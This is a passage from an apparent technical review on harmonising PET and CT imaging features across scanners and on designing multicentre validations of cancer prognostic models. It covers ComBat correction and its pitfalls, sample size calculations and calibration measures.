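Converting a sharp image to a soft one mostly removes detail. Converting a soft image to a sharp one is riskier, because the network has to replace some detail that the soft image has lost, and it does so with whatever was typical in its training scans. It could add texture that a tumour doesn't have, or smooth away an irregular edge of a kind that was rare in those scans. Mali and colleagues list artefacts, unstable training and the need for large datasets among the risks of image conversion. Measuring agreement between scanners can't reveal lost detail, because images that have lost the same detail can still agree.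 A better check is to compare converted images with real reconstructions of the same patients, and then test the prognostic model on both.

### How ComBat corrects a feature

ComBat, a statistical method from genetics, corrects features that software has already calculated, so researchers don't need the images. It assumes that

feature = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average and Xβ is the effect of known patient characteristics, called covariates, such as stage. The centre adds a shift, γ, and multiplies the remaining variation, ε, by a scale, δ. ComBat estimates these quantities from a group of patients at each centre and then removes the centre's effects:

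corrected feature = (feature − α − Xβ − γ) ÷ δ + α + Xβ

Orlhac and colleagues simulated SUVmax at several centres. At centre A, the average was 8 and the standard deviation was 3. At centre B, which had a sharper scanner, the average was 12 and the standard deviation was 4. With A as the reference and no covariates, α is 8, B's shift is 4 and B's scale is 4/3. A tumour that measures 16 at B is therefore corrected to (16 − 8 − 4) ÷ (4/3) + 8 = 11. This moves the reading from one standard deviation above B's average to one standard deviation above A's.

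Each feature and type of tissue needs its own correction. When Orlhac and colleagues compared real scans from two centres, they had to multiply SUVmax by 1.05 and add 0.07 in the liver, but multiply by 1.13 and add 1.84 in breast tumours. Because the liver is large, blur barely affects it, so a correction based on the liver would leave most of the difference between the two centres' tumour measurements in place.

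ComBat can also adapt a cut-off to a new measurement method without using outcome data. In the REMARC lymphoma study, a cut-off of 242 cm³ suited the reference tumour volumes but was too high for the automated ones. ComBat converted it to 119 cm³, close to the best cut-off chosen using outcome data, 112 cm³. The new cut-off identified 64% of the patients with a poor outcome, up from 41%, but correctly classified only 58% of the others, down from 77%. The automated volumes still ranked the patients in the same order, so the gain came from moving the cut-off.

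### Where the correction can go wrong

ComBat can remove real differences between patients along with differences between scanners. In another of the simulations, half the patients at centre A had advanced cancer, compared with 90% at centre B. The average SUVmax at A was 8 in limited disease and 10 in advanced disease, and B's scanner added 4 to both. If ComBat doesn't adjust for stage, it gives both centres an average of 9, although B's should be 9.8 because more of its patients have advanced disease. An average patient with advanced disease at B ends up at about 9.2 instead of 10, so a model that uses SUVmax would underestimate that patient's risk.

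Including stage as a covariate solves the problem in the simulation. In practice, researchers can only include what hospitals have recorded, and important details such as HPV status are often missing.

The method also needs enough patients, and Orlhac and colleagues recommend at least 20 to 30 from each centre and the same number for each category of a covariate. A hospital therefore can't correct the scan of its first patient. If it changes its reconstruction settings, it may need to collect scans from a new group of patients.

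Researchers must also decide how to group scans for correction. Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, studied CT scans of 422 people with lung cancer from one hospital with several scanners. Four of six scanner settings still had a detectable effect on the features after they corrected for the manufacturer, but none did when they corrected for the reconstruction kernel instead. However, the kernel was missing from 23% of the records.

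A more serious error is to give ComBat the outcomes. *Improved generalized ComBat methods for harmonization of radiomic features* treated death and survival time as covariates to preserve, then used the corrected features to predict survival. Suppose SUVmax is 2 units higher on average in patients who die, and ComBat's scale factor for one centre is 4/3. Two patients at that centre with the same measured SUVmax would get corrected values 0.5 apart if one died and the other lived. The model can then learn from a difference that the correction created. Nobody could calculate the corrected value for a new patient, because the outcome isn't known yet.

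*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) found that when the outcome was more common at some sites than at others, improvements attributed to ComBat came from using the test patients' outcomes to estimate the correction. Using only their images is still a problem, because the model is then not finished before the test. A hospital can avoid this by estimating the correction from earlier patients and keeping it unchanged when testing the model on later ones.

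ComBat is less well established for deep features, the numbers a network calculates from an image. A network may produce thousands of them, and ComBat corrects the average and spread of each but not the relationships between them, which can still differ between scanners. *Investigation of ComBat Harmonization on Radiomic and Deep Features* found that ComBat could align deep features from different MRI scanners, but did not test outcome predictions.

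Mali and colleagues tested survival predictions using features from a pre-trained CT network that received cubes of three sizes around the tumour. With the smallest and largest cubes, the C-index rose by 0.01 to 0.03 after ComBat correction. With the middle size, it fell from 0.51 to 0.43, and from 0.75 to 0.57 when the model also used clinical data. The score of 0.43 is worse than chance, which may mean that this particular model was fitted badly, but developers can't assume that ComBat is harmless.

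### Does ComBat improve predictions?

Orlhac and colleagues, who helped to introduce ComBat to PET, counted 51 radiomics papers that used it. Performance improved with ComBat in 41% of the papers and did not improve in 18%. The other 41% gave only the harmonised results, so readers can't tell whether ComBat helped.

Some harmonization gains are large, but they come from easier tasks than predicting outcomes. *Impact of ComBat Harmonization on PET Radiomics-Based Tissue Classification* (2022) pooled scans of 200 patients from four scanners to tell healthy tissues apart. ComBat raised accuracy from about 60% to about 85% with a combined set of features. In *Optimization and validation of 18F-DCFPyL PET radiomics-based machine learning models*, ComBat changed the external AUC of prostate cancer models by between −0.03 and +0.18. Those models predicted pathology findings, such as cancer in the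 lymph nodes, rather than patients' later outcomes.

Tests on later outcomes show much less. van der Reijd, Guerendel and colleagues (2023), in *Independent validation of CT radiomics models in colorectal liver metastases*, tested whether three existing models could predict whether liver tumours would regrow after doctors destroyed them with heat. The table shows how their combined clinical and radiomics model performed at a new hospital, along with results from the two lung cancer studies. The scores are AUCs for Lozano-Montoya and colleagues and C-indices for the others.

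| Study and outcome | Test | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali and colleagues: lung cancer survival, tumour texture | 272 patients, all but six from hospitals in the training data | 0.674 | 0.690 |
| The same, with clinical data | the same patients | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Lozano-Montoya and colleagues: two-year lung cancer survival | cross-validation at one hospital | 0.594 | 0.584 |
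| van der Reijd and colleagues: regrowth of liver tumours | 52 patients at a new hospital | 0.499 | 0.498 |

The liver model had scored 0.78 in its original study but lost all its predictive value in validation, and ComBat recovered none of it. This was a difficult test for ComBat because the 91 patients at the two validation hospitals had been scanned on 19 machines. That left fewer than five patients per machine on average, so the team had to treat each hospital's patients as one group. But the model also failed on new patients from the hospital where the team had developed it. This suggests that overfitting, which scanner corrections cannot fix, was a large part of the problem.

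A PET model for oesophageal cancer failed in a similar way. Foley, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *External validation of a prognostic model incorporating quantitative PET image features*, developed and internally tested the model on 403 patients, then applied it to 46 others. Survival did not differ significantly between the model's four risk groups in these 46 patients (p = 0.70), and harmonising the PET features did not significantly change the result. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from harmonisation.

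*External Validation of an MRI-Derived Radiomics Model to Predict Biochemical Recurrence* reported that a prostate cancer model worked on external patients, with no significant difference between its harmonised and unharmonised versions. *Radiomic Phenotypes for Improving Early Prediction of Survival* reported a more favourable result. The C-index for lung cancer survival rose from 0.65 to 0.69 when the team added a ComBat-corrected radiomic grouping to age and general health, but they tested the model on the same patients they had used to fit it, all from one institution.

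Lozano-Montoya and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. Besides lung cancer survival, they predicted lung cancer stage and the response of breast cancer to drug treatment, and they tested the breast cancer models on three outside groups. Their method removed most of the scanner effect from the CT features, reducing a measure of how strongly patients cluster by scanner setting from 0.276 to 0.032. But AUC did not differ significantly between their method and the alternatives, including no correction, in any of 24 comparisons. For lung cancer survival, the 95% interval for the difference in AUC from uncorrected features ran from a loss of 0.064 to a gain of 0.045, so a small benefit is possible.

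Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Correcting a hospital's shift adds the same amount to every patient's score there, so the patients stay in the same order. Only correcting the scale can reorder them, because it changes how much each feature counts. ComBat can therefore improve cut-offs, predicted risks and comparisons between patients from different hospitals while hardly changing the C-index within one hospital. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues add that the scanner effects they removed may have had little to do with the outcome.

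### Training a network to tolerate scanner differences

None of the teams in the 2021 HECKTOR competition used a dedicated harmonisation method, according to Andrearczyk and colleagues. The teams rescaled the image values, and some used leave-one-centre-out validation to choose models that worked across hospitals. Developers can also train models to tolerate scanner differences.

The simplest way to make a network less sensitive to scanner differences is augmentation. Each time the network sees a training scan, software changes it at random, for example by blurring it, adding noise or multiplying every SUV by a number between 0.8 and 1.2. The outcome label stays the same, so the loss rises if the risk score depends on those changes. Augmentation takes little extra work and needs no data from the new hospital. But it works only to the extent that the simulated changes resemble real ones, and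 simulated CT kernels can be poor substitutes. Augmentation that is too strong can also make the network ignore useful information, such as a 20% difference in SUV that helps predict the outcome.

Domain-adversarial training tries to hide the hospital from the network. A second, smaller network attempts to identify the hospital from the first network's features, and the first is trained to predict the outcome while making that attempt fail:

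loss = outcome loss − λ × hospital loss

The developer chooses λ, the weight that training gives to hiding which hospital a scan came from. Like ComBat without covariates, this approach can discard a genuine predictor of outcome. If one hospital treats larger tumours, tumour volume helps identify the hospital, so training pushes the network to ignore volume. A fair test of either method would train the same network with and without the method and compare the two versions at hospitals that supplied no training data.

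Training on data from many hospitals exposes a network to real rather than simulated variation. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans, but federated learning can train a network without pooling them. Each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own patients and shares only the weights. The system averages the weights, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and sends the result back for another round of training.

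Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, tested swarm learning, which has no central coordinator. They trained a network to detect cancer in breast MRI scans from the United States, Switzerland and Britain, then tested it at two hospitals that had supplied no training data.

| AUC | Aachen | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Best network trained at one site | 0.743 | 0.729 |
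| Network trained across three sites | 0.807 | 0.821 |

The gain at new hospitals is clear, but it may come as much from the amount of data as from its variety, because the joint network was trained on 1,225 patients and the best single-site network on 651. The task was also detection, where every scan has a definite answer.

Outcome models are harder to train across hospitals without pooling data, because each hospital may have only a few relapses. But if each hospital calculates the Cox loss by comparing only its own patients, raising all their scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the network gains nothing directly from recognising where a scan came from. Developers who have pooled their data can get the same protection by comparing only patients from the same hospital.

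### Pre-training on unlabelled scans

Pre-training addresses the shortage of outcome data by letting a network learn from scans without it. In DINOv2, the method that De Maeyer and colleagues used for PET in October 2026, two copies of a network receive different views of the same image. One copy, the student, learns to reproduce the output of the other, the teacher, and to fill in hidden patches. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. To do this well, the student has to find features that stay the same across views, but the method doesn't guarantee that these features also stay the same across scanners.

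The team compared three networks of the same type that differed mainly in their pre-training images. They tested each one as described earlier, keeping the network fixed and grouping the HECKTOR patients by hospital. They scored the relapse predictions with Uno's C-index.

| Pre-training images | Images alone | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.617 | 0.634 |
| CT, MRI and ultrasound | 0.564 | 0.606 |
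| Everyday photographs | 0.558 | 0.596 |
| None (clinical data only) | – | 0.623 |

With images alone, PET pre-training did significantly better than either alternative, by 0.05 to 0.06. Part of this lead may come from the data leak described earlier, since only the PET network was pre-trained on the HECKTOR scans. The leak is less likely to explain the whole lead, though, because the PET network also did better on scans it had not been pre-trained on, both at outlining prostate cancer and at recognising abnormal scans when labels were scarce.

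The comparison doesn't include a network trained from scratch, so it shows that PET scans are better pre-training material than other images but doesn't measure how much pre-training itself helps. Adding the PET features to clinical data raised the C-index by only 0.011. Large-scale pre-training also doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. In the study by Guetarni and colleagues, the performance of features from two pre-trained CT networks fell almost to chance on a second dataset.

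Of the remedies here with published comparisons, PET pre-training has the best evidence of improving outcome prediction at hospitals outside the training folds, though that evidence comes from one dataset with some data leakage. EARL and smoothing have made PET measurements more consistent, and ComBat has done the same for radiomic features, but none of the three has been shown to improve prediction of relapse or survival at new hospitals. They are still worth using when a fixed cut-off or a stated risk depends on the measurement, provided the model is tested with the same correction included.

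## How should a multicentre validation be designed?

A good multicentre validation applies one unchanged model to nearly all eligible patients at several hospitals that contributed nothing to its development. The hospitals should differ in scanners, patients and treatment, but these features should not all change together from one hospital to the next. The validation also needs many patients. If a fifth of patients relapse and the model's AUC is about 0.70, measuring the AUC to within 0.05 takes about 650 patients. Measuring the accuracy of the predicted risks just as precisely can take more than 2,000.

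### Intended use and target patients

The team first decides who will use the prediction, for which patients, and at what point in their care. This determines which data the model may use. Many head and neck cancer models need a tumour outline, which doctors usually draw when they plan radiotherapy. A model that depends on this outline can't help them choose between surgery and radiotherapy, because they make that choice earlier.

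A model's intended use also determines which patients the validation should include. In 2022, the HECKTOR organisers included only patients whose cancer had disappeared completely after treatment. Nobody can identify those patients from a scan taken before treatment, so the results are more relevant to planning follow-up than to choosing a treatment. Collins and colleagues recommend a separate validation for each population in which doctors plan to use a model.

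### Freezing the model and registering a protocol

The team then freezes the model, which should include the network's weights, every preprocessing step, the outlining method, any scanner correction, the risk cut-offs and the rule for missing inputs. For example, before the whole-body lymphoma network of Ferrández and colleagues receives a scan, software resamples it to 4 mm voxels, caps SUVs at 40 and removes the brain. To find the brain, the software starts from the hottest voxel along the middle of the image, tries SUV thresholds of 4, 2.5 and 2, and chooses one based on the size of the resulting region. A team that adjusted these thresholds after poor results at a new hospital would be changing the model.

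The next step is a protocol that fixes the hospitals, exclusions, outcome, sample size and main measures, and states what result would count as inadequate. With archived scans, the outcomes already exist, so registering the protocol offers little protection unless the team does it before seeing those outcomes. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the current reporting standard, requires authors to say where readers can find the protocol and registration, but they can comply by stating that they have neither.

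### Who runs the test

A team with no stake in the model should run the test, but such teams have little incentive to do so. Collins and colleagues suspect that journals prefer papers on new models to validation studies, particularly those with unexciting results. As a workable compromise, the developers can supply sealed software while an independent statistician holds the outcome data, much as the HECKTOR organisers do.

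The people who judge the outcomes should not know the model's predictions. A follow-up scan can be ambiguous, and a doctor who knows that the model predicted a high risk may be more likely to call a faint spot a relapse. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. Likewise, anyone who corrects a tumour outline should not know whether the patient relapsed. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging whether a study's results are biased, includes both points.

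### Four designs compared

| Design | What the team tests | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-centre-out validation | Several versions of the model, each trained without one centre | The training method works across these centres | The final model remains untested at a new centre |
| One outside hospital | The finished model | The model works at that hospital, for now | The hospital may not be typical |
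| Many outside hospitals | The finished model | The model works across a range of similar hospitals | Cost, and the need for common definitions |
| Scans from completed trials | The finished model | The model works for patients who met the trials' entry rules | Selected patients, and often older scanners and treatments |

Leave-one-centre-out validation is most useful during development because it can reveal a problem while the team can still fix it. Collins and colleagues describe its use for a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The developers had data on 74,944 people in nine British regions and held out one region at a time. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

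Every region in that study had more than 3,000 people, whereas imaging datasets are often small and unevenly split between centres. In the 2026 HECKTOR data, holding out MD Anderson would remove 59% of the training patients, so the tested model would be trained on far less data than the final model. Holding out Zürich would leave a test set of 11 patients, perhaps two of whom relapsed.

A test at one outside hospital is useful to that hospital but may mislead others. The pancreatic cancer model described earlier had an AUC of 0.57 at one outside centre and 0.68 at another. Of the four designs, only testing at many hospitals can show how much a finished model's accuracy varies in ordinary care.

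Completed trials offer careful follow-up and well-recorded treatment at low cost, but their entry rules make patients more alike. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a study that tested 104 cardiovascular models on trial data. The models' median AUC or C-index was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for the narrower case mix raised the trial median to 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the drop. A model trained on routine measurements can also be less accurate on trial data because trials follow strict measurement protocols.

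### Why a random split does not test a new centre

A random split of pooled data normally puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets, however large the dataset. A network's test performance can therefore benefit from anything it has learned about individual hospitals.

A study of hip fractures, also cited in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, shows how large this benefit might be. Researchers trained a network on X-rays from several sites and tested it on a random subset of the patients.

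| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.78 |
| Patients with and without fractures matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, urgency of the request and other hospital factors | 0.52 |

Once the groups were alike in all these respects, the network was barely better than chance. It may still have learned something about fractures. Doctors request urgent X-rays for patients who seem more likely to have a fracture, so matching on urgency may have removed some real differences between the patients. But the random split alone couldn't have revealed the problem.

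### Choosing the centres

If two hospitals differ in scanner, patients and treatment, comparing them can't show which difference affects the model. For a head and neck cancer model, four hospitals with the right combinations of these factors would provide much more information.

| Hospital | Scanner | HPV-related cancers | Chemotherapy with radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | older | uncommon | few patients |
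| 2 | older | common | most patients |
| 3 | newer | uncommon | most patients |
| 4 | newer | common | few patients |

Hospitals 1 and 2 have older scanners, and hospitals 3 and 4 have newer ones. Each pair has one hospital where HPV-related cancers are common and one where most patients receive chemotherapy. Differences in HPV status and treatment therefore roughly cancel out when the team compares the average AUC of the two pairs. The team can also use the same AUCs to compare hospitals by HPV status and by treatment.

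The comparison can still mislead if the features interact, for example if chemotherapy changes the model's accuracy only in patients without HPV. Hospitals also differ in ways the table doesn't cover, so the team needs two or three hospitals for each row, or about eight to twelve in total. Real hospitals won't fit the table exactly, but the team can still list each candidate hospital's features in advance and avoid a selection such as one where all the newer scanners are at hospitals that give most patients chemotherapy.

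The team can test the effect of reconstruction without adding hospitals, by comparing two reconstructions of the same scans wherever the raw data still exist. A hospital with two scanners can also help separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients, as long as staff don't send sicker patients to one scanner.

Spreading patients across more hospitals also gives a more precise estimate of the model's average accuracy. Suppose its true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 650 patients divided equally among ten hospitals, the average AUC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. With the same number divided between two hospitals, the margin is about 0.09, because one unusual hospital would shift the average more.

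### Exclusions

The simplest way to get a realistic group of patients is to include every eligible patient scanned between two dates. The lymphoma test was more selective, using 496 of the 847 available scans (59%).

In the two trials that supplied the training data, patients were excluded for reasons including incomplete scans, missing scan records, failed quality checks and no tumour with visible tracer uptake. Some were also excluded because they had a different type of lymphoma or treatment, which is reasonable because the model wasn't meant for them. But the exclusions for incomplete scans, missing records and failed checks removed patients the model was meant for.

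Excluding 351 of the 847 scans could hide a serious weakness. The whole-body network had an AUC of about 0.65 on the remaining 496. If it were no better than chance on the excluded scans, its AUC on all 847 would be roughly 0.59. This assumption is pessimistic, but the published result can't rule it out.

The team would get a better test by running the model on every scan the software can process and reporting the results with and without those that fail the quality checks. If the checks will be part of routine use, the team should freeze them with the model and report how many patients receive no prediction.

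### Missing outcomes and missing inputs

Ferrández and colleagues also excluded patients from the lymphoma training data if they left follow-up within two years or died of unrelated causes. A validation should include such patients, because nobody knows at the time of the scan who they will be.

Suppose 100 patients have a scan. Ten relapse in the first year, and 40 leave follow-up at the end of that year. Ten of the remaining 50 relapse in the second year.

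| How the team treats the 40 patients | Estimated two-year relapse risk |
|---|---|
| Excludes them | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% |
| Counts them as free of relapse | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Uses their first year only | 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28% |

The last method is standard for censored data, and it is accurate if the patients who left had the same risk as those who stayed. A model whose predictions averaged 28% would then be right, but the other two methods would make it look clearly wrong. Deaths from other causes need a different method, because a patient who has died can no longer relapse. Riley and colleagues recommend treating such deaths as competing events.

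Inputs can be missing too, as HPV status was for 36% of the 2022 HECKTOR patients. If the developers specified how to handle a missing value, Riley and colleagues advise testing that method. Otherwise, the validation team may need to compare several, such as filling the gap with one estimate or with a range of plausible values. Riley and colleagues describe the best choice as unresolved. Doctors must be able to use any chosen method in the clinic, so it can't rely on the patient's later outcome.

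### How many patients?

An older rule requires at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider this only a starting point, because the required number also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary. They propose choosing how precise each result should be and then calculating how many patients that requires.

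Their example is a planned test of the covid-19 model, with an expected event rate of 43% and an AUC of 0.77.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events ÷ predicted events | 0.22 | 423 |
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 |

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme or too similar to one another; the ideal value is 1. The team needs the largest of the calculated sample sizes, 949 patients with about 408 events. The rule of 100 events would have required only 233 patients. Anyone who copies the software command printed in the article should check it first, because it contains a target of 0.12 instead of 0.22 for the ratio of observed to predicted events, which would raise the requirement for this ratio from 423 patients to about 1,400.

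The same approach works for a cancer model where 20% of patients relapse within two years. For the ratio of observed to predicted events, the formula is:

patients = (1 − event rate) ÷ (event rate × SE²)

SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. Suppose the team expects a ratio of 1 and wants a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.22. The logarithm of 1.22 is 0.199, and dividing it by 1.96 gives an SE of 0.101. The team therefore needs 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.101²), or about 390 patients.

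The other two calculations also depend on how well the model ranks patients. The table assumes an AUC of 0.70, well-calibrated predictions, and predicted log-odds that follow a bell-shaped distribution both in patients who relapse and in those who don't.

| Measure | Target 95% interval | Patients | Relapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ÷ predicted relapses | 0.82 to 1.22 | 390 | 78 |
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.75 | 650 | 130 |
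| Calibration slope | 0.85 to 1.15 | 2,330 | 466 |

Estimating the calibration slope takes so many patients because a model with an AUC of 0.70 gives most of them fairly similar risks, so it is hard to tell whether the predictions are too far apart. A model with a higher AUC needs fewer patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of the model for blood clots in the leg described earlier, with an event rate of about 22%. The confidence interval for the slope was 0.46 wide with 461 patients and 0.33 wide with 922. These results imply that a width of 0.30 would take about 1,100 patients.

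If 20% of patients have the event, a validation needs 500 patients to meet the rule of 100 events. An AUC of 0.70 could then be estimated to within about 0.06, which may be good enough. But the confidence interval for the calibration slope would run from about 0.68 to 1.32, so the validation could easily miss predictions that are much too extreme.

Few imaging studies could recruit 2,330 patients, but a less precise slope may be acceptable. Riley and colleagues suggest simulating many tests of the planned size and plotting their calibration curves together. If the curves agree closely near the risk at which doctors would change treatment, the test may be large enough. In the covid-19 example, increasing the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients made the curves only slightly more consistent.

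If doctors will use a cut-off, the sample size calculation should also cover its accuracy. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* extends the method to do this. For example, if a cut-off is expected to identify 70% of the patients who relapse, measuring that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 relapses, or 405 patients if 20% of them relapse.

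These figures assume that the team knows every patient's outcome at two years. When some patients leave the study early, Riley and colleagues recommend simulating the study with realistic follow-up. The team should also allow for missing data. If 5% of patients will lack an outcome or a prediction, it should recruit 685 to end up with 650. If it could use only 59% of the scans, as in the lymphoma test, it would need about 1,110. Recruiting more patients would restore the sample size, but the results would still not apply to the kinds of patients left out.

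A study with enough patients overall may still have too few at each hospital to estimate the model's performance there precisely. If ten hospitals supply 65 patients each, every hospital has about 13 relapses, and its AUC has a margin of error of about 0.16. Reducing that margin to 0.10 takes about 164 patients per hospital, or 1,640 in all.

### Reporting standards and risk of bias

TRIPOD+AI is a list of 27 items that authors should report. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge how far they can trust the results, and 18 of its questions are about testing a model. The table compares the two on the main design decisions.

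| Design decision | What authors report under TRIPOD+AI | What readers judge with PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Entry criteria, and the number of patients at each stage of the study | Whether the exclusions left a representative group |
| Images | Processing and quality checks | Whether processing was similar for all patients |
| Missing data | How the team handled them, and why it omitted any data | Whether the team handled missing and censored data appropriately |
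| Sample size | How the team chose it, with any calculation | Whether the size was reasonable |
| Separation from development | Differences between development and test data | Whether the team avoided leakage |
| Centres | Their number and location, and any analysis of how performance varied | No separate question |

A study can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still be poorly designed, because the checklist covers only reporting. The lymphoma team could satisfy the item on omitted data by giving a reason for each of the 351 missing scans, but a reader using PROBAST+AI would still have to judge whether the remaining 496 represented the patients doctors would see. Moons and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a model from the quality of its test, since a sound test can reliably show that a model is poor.

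The 2024 version of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers exclusions, missing data, the scanning protocol and the intended sample size, according to *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*. It also covers whether the team separated training and test data by hospital, patient or image. A test at new hospitals should separate them by hospital.

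*METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)* (Kocak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2024) introduced a quality score for radiomics studies. The score has 30 items and also applies to deep learning, as *Predicting early response to ablative radiotherapy in oligometastatic disease* explains. A study with a fatal flaw can still score well overall, because good marks for image processing can offset a weak test.

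Basic reporting has often been poor. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, a 2021 review of neural networks that diagnose cancer, found that half of the studies documented no more than two separate datasets. Without a third, the published score may come from the same patients whose data were used to select the model.

### Why validation does not end

Ben Van Calster and his co-authors argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a single validation describes a model's performance only at the hospitals and in the period studied, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

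EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, shows how a model's predicted risks can become less accurate over time. In Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the same period, partly because the mix of patients had changed. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so its AUC did not reveal that the predicted risks had become far too high.

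Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If doctors give stronger treatment to patients with a high predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer of them relapse than the model predicted.

The paper also rejects simple pass marks, such as an AUC above 0.7 or a confidence interval that includes the original AUC. The second is easier to meet with a small study. The lung cancer model whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.66 had an external confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.73, so it would fail the second test. With a quarter of the patients, the interval would be about twice as wide and include 0.78, so the same model would pass.

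They accept that good, consistent results from dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring. They advise testing a model locally before using it, monitoring it afterwards and updating it when its predictions drift.

A full local test is often impossible in cancer imaging. A hospital with 50 eligible patients a year and a 20% relapse rate would need 13 years to reach 650 patients, and it would probably replace its scanner before then. A more realistic approach is for the hospital to check that its images and predicted risks resemble those from the multicentre test, then pool its outcomes with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the model.

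## What should be measured besides how well patients are ranked?

A validation should also show whether the predicted risks are accurate, whether using them would improve decisions, and how much the results vary between centres. The C-index and AUC don't measure any of these. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two heart disease models on two million people in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. If everyone with a predicted ten-year risk of at least 20% were treated, 206 of every 1,000 men would have been selected using the second model, compared with 110 using the first.

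Cancer studies often omit calibration. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction*, a 2026 review of oral cancer models, found that it was almost never assessed. However, *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection* reports that many studies of early liver cancer recurrence include a calibration curve.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration has to be measured at a fixed time, such as two years after the scan, because a model can err in opposite directions at different times. In *Validation of the prognostic model “oncologiq palliative”*, a clinical model for head and neck cancer overestimated survival at six months and underestimated it at one year in the same external patients.

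A network trained with the Cox loss gives only a risk score, g. Converting it to a risk by time t requires the baseline:

risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(g)

Here S₀(t) is the chance that a patient with a score of 0 is still free of relapse at time t. Royston and Altman (2013) explain in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* that an unspecified baseline makes such models hard to validate. If developers release a network without S₀(t), other teams can test its ranking but not its predicted risks.

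The simplest calibration measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the number of relapses divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A value below 1 means that the model predicts too many relapses. Two further measures come from a regression fitted to the new patients:

log-odds of relapse = a + b × predicted log-odds

The team estimates the calibration intercept, a, with b fixed at 1. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means predictions are too high on average. For the calibration slope, the team estimates a and b together and reports b. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too similar to one another.

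A model can rank patients well and still have a calibration slope far below or above the ideal value of 1. In *Association between preoperative neutrophil percentage-to-albumin ratio and survival outcomes*, a colorectal cancer model had an external C-index of 0.69 for survival but a slope of 0.37. In *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence*, a liver cancer model had a C-index of 0.89 among 62 external patients and a slope of 2.7. The 16 patients at lowest risk had an average predicted risk of 22%, but none relapsed. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the slope ran from 1.9 to 46.

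No single number fully describes calibration. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 1.01, but the calibration slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risk among patients with predictions above 20%. A calibration curve shows this, and they recommend a smooth one with a confidence interval. Many studies plot only ten dots, one for each tenth of the patients. In this example, nine of the dots would have been below 20%, leaving only one in the range where the model overestimated risk.

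Censored patients complicate the curve. One solution is to give each patient a pseudo-value:

pseudo-value = n × risk in all n patients − (n − 1) × risk without this patient

For the five invented patients from the first section, the standard method for censored data estimates a 70% risk of relapse by month 36. Without patient C, who left at month 20, the estimate is 75%. C's pseudo-value is therefore 5 × 0.70 − 4 × 0.75, or 0.5, so C counts as half a relapse. Some pseudo-values fall below 0 or above 1, but their average here equals the overall risk of 70%, and software can fit a smooth curve through them. Calculating them separately within narrow bands of predicted risk makes the result less dependent on the usual assumption that leaving is unrelated to risk.

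### A model that predicts too many relapses

Suppose a model predicts an average two-year relapse risk of 30% for 300 patients at a centre, all with complete follow-up, but only 20% of them relapse within two years.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected relapses | Observed relapses | Risk after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100 | 15 | 9 | 9% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 19 | 19% |
| 45% | 100 | 45 | 32 | 32% |
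| All | 300 | 90 | 60 | 20% |

The O/E is 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67. If doctors add chemotherapy when the predicted risk is 25% or more, they will give it to 200 patients. For 100 of them, the predicted risk is 30% but the actual risk is 19%, so under the doctors' own rule they should not receive it. The model's predictions don't identify which 19 of these 100 patients will relapse.

The calibration intercept is −0.575, so the team multiplies everyone's predicted odds by exp(−0.575), or 0.56. A predicted risk of 30% is odds of 0.43, which become 0.24, or a risk of 19%. For a Cox-type network, the team would instead raise the baseline survival, S₀, at two years. Either correction leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.66.

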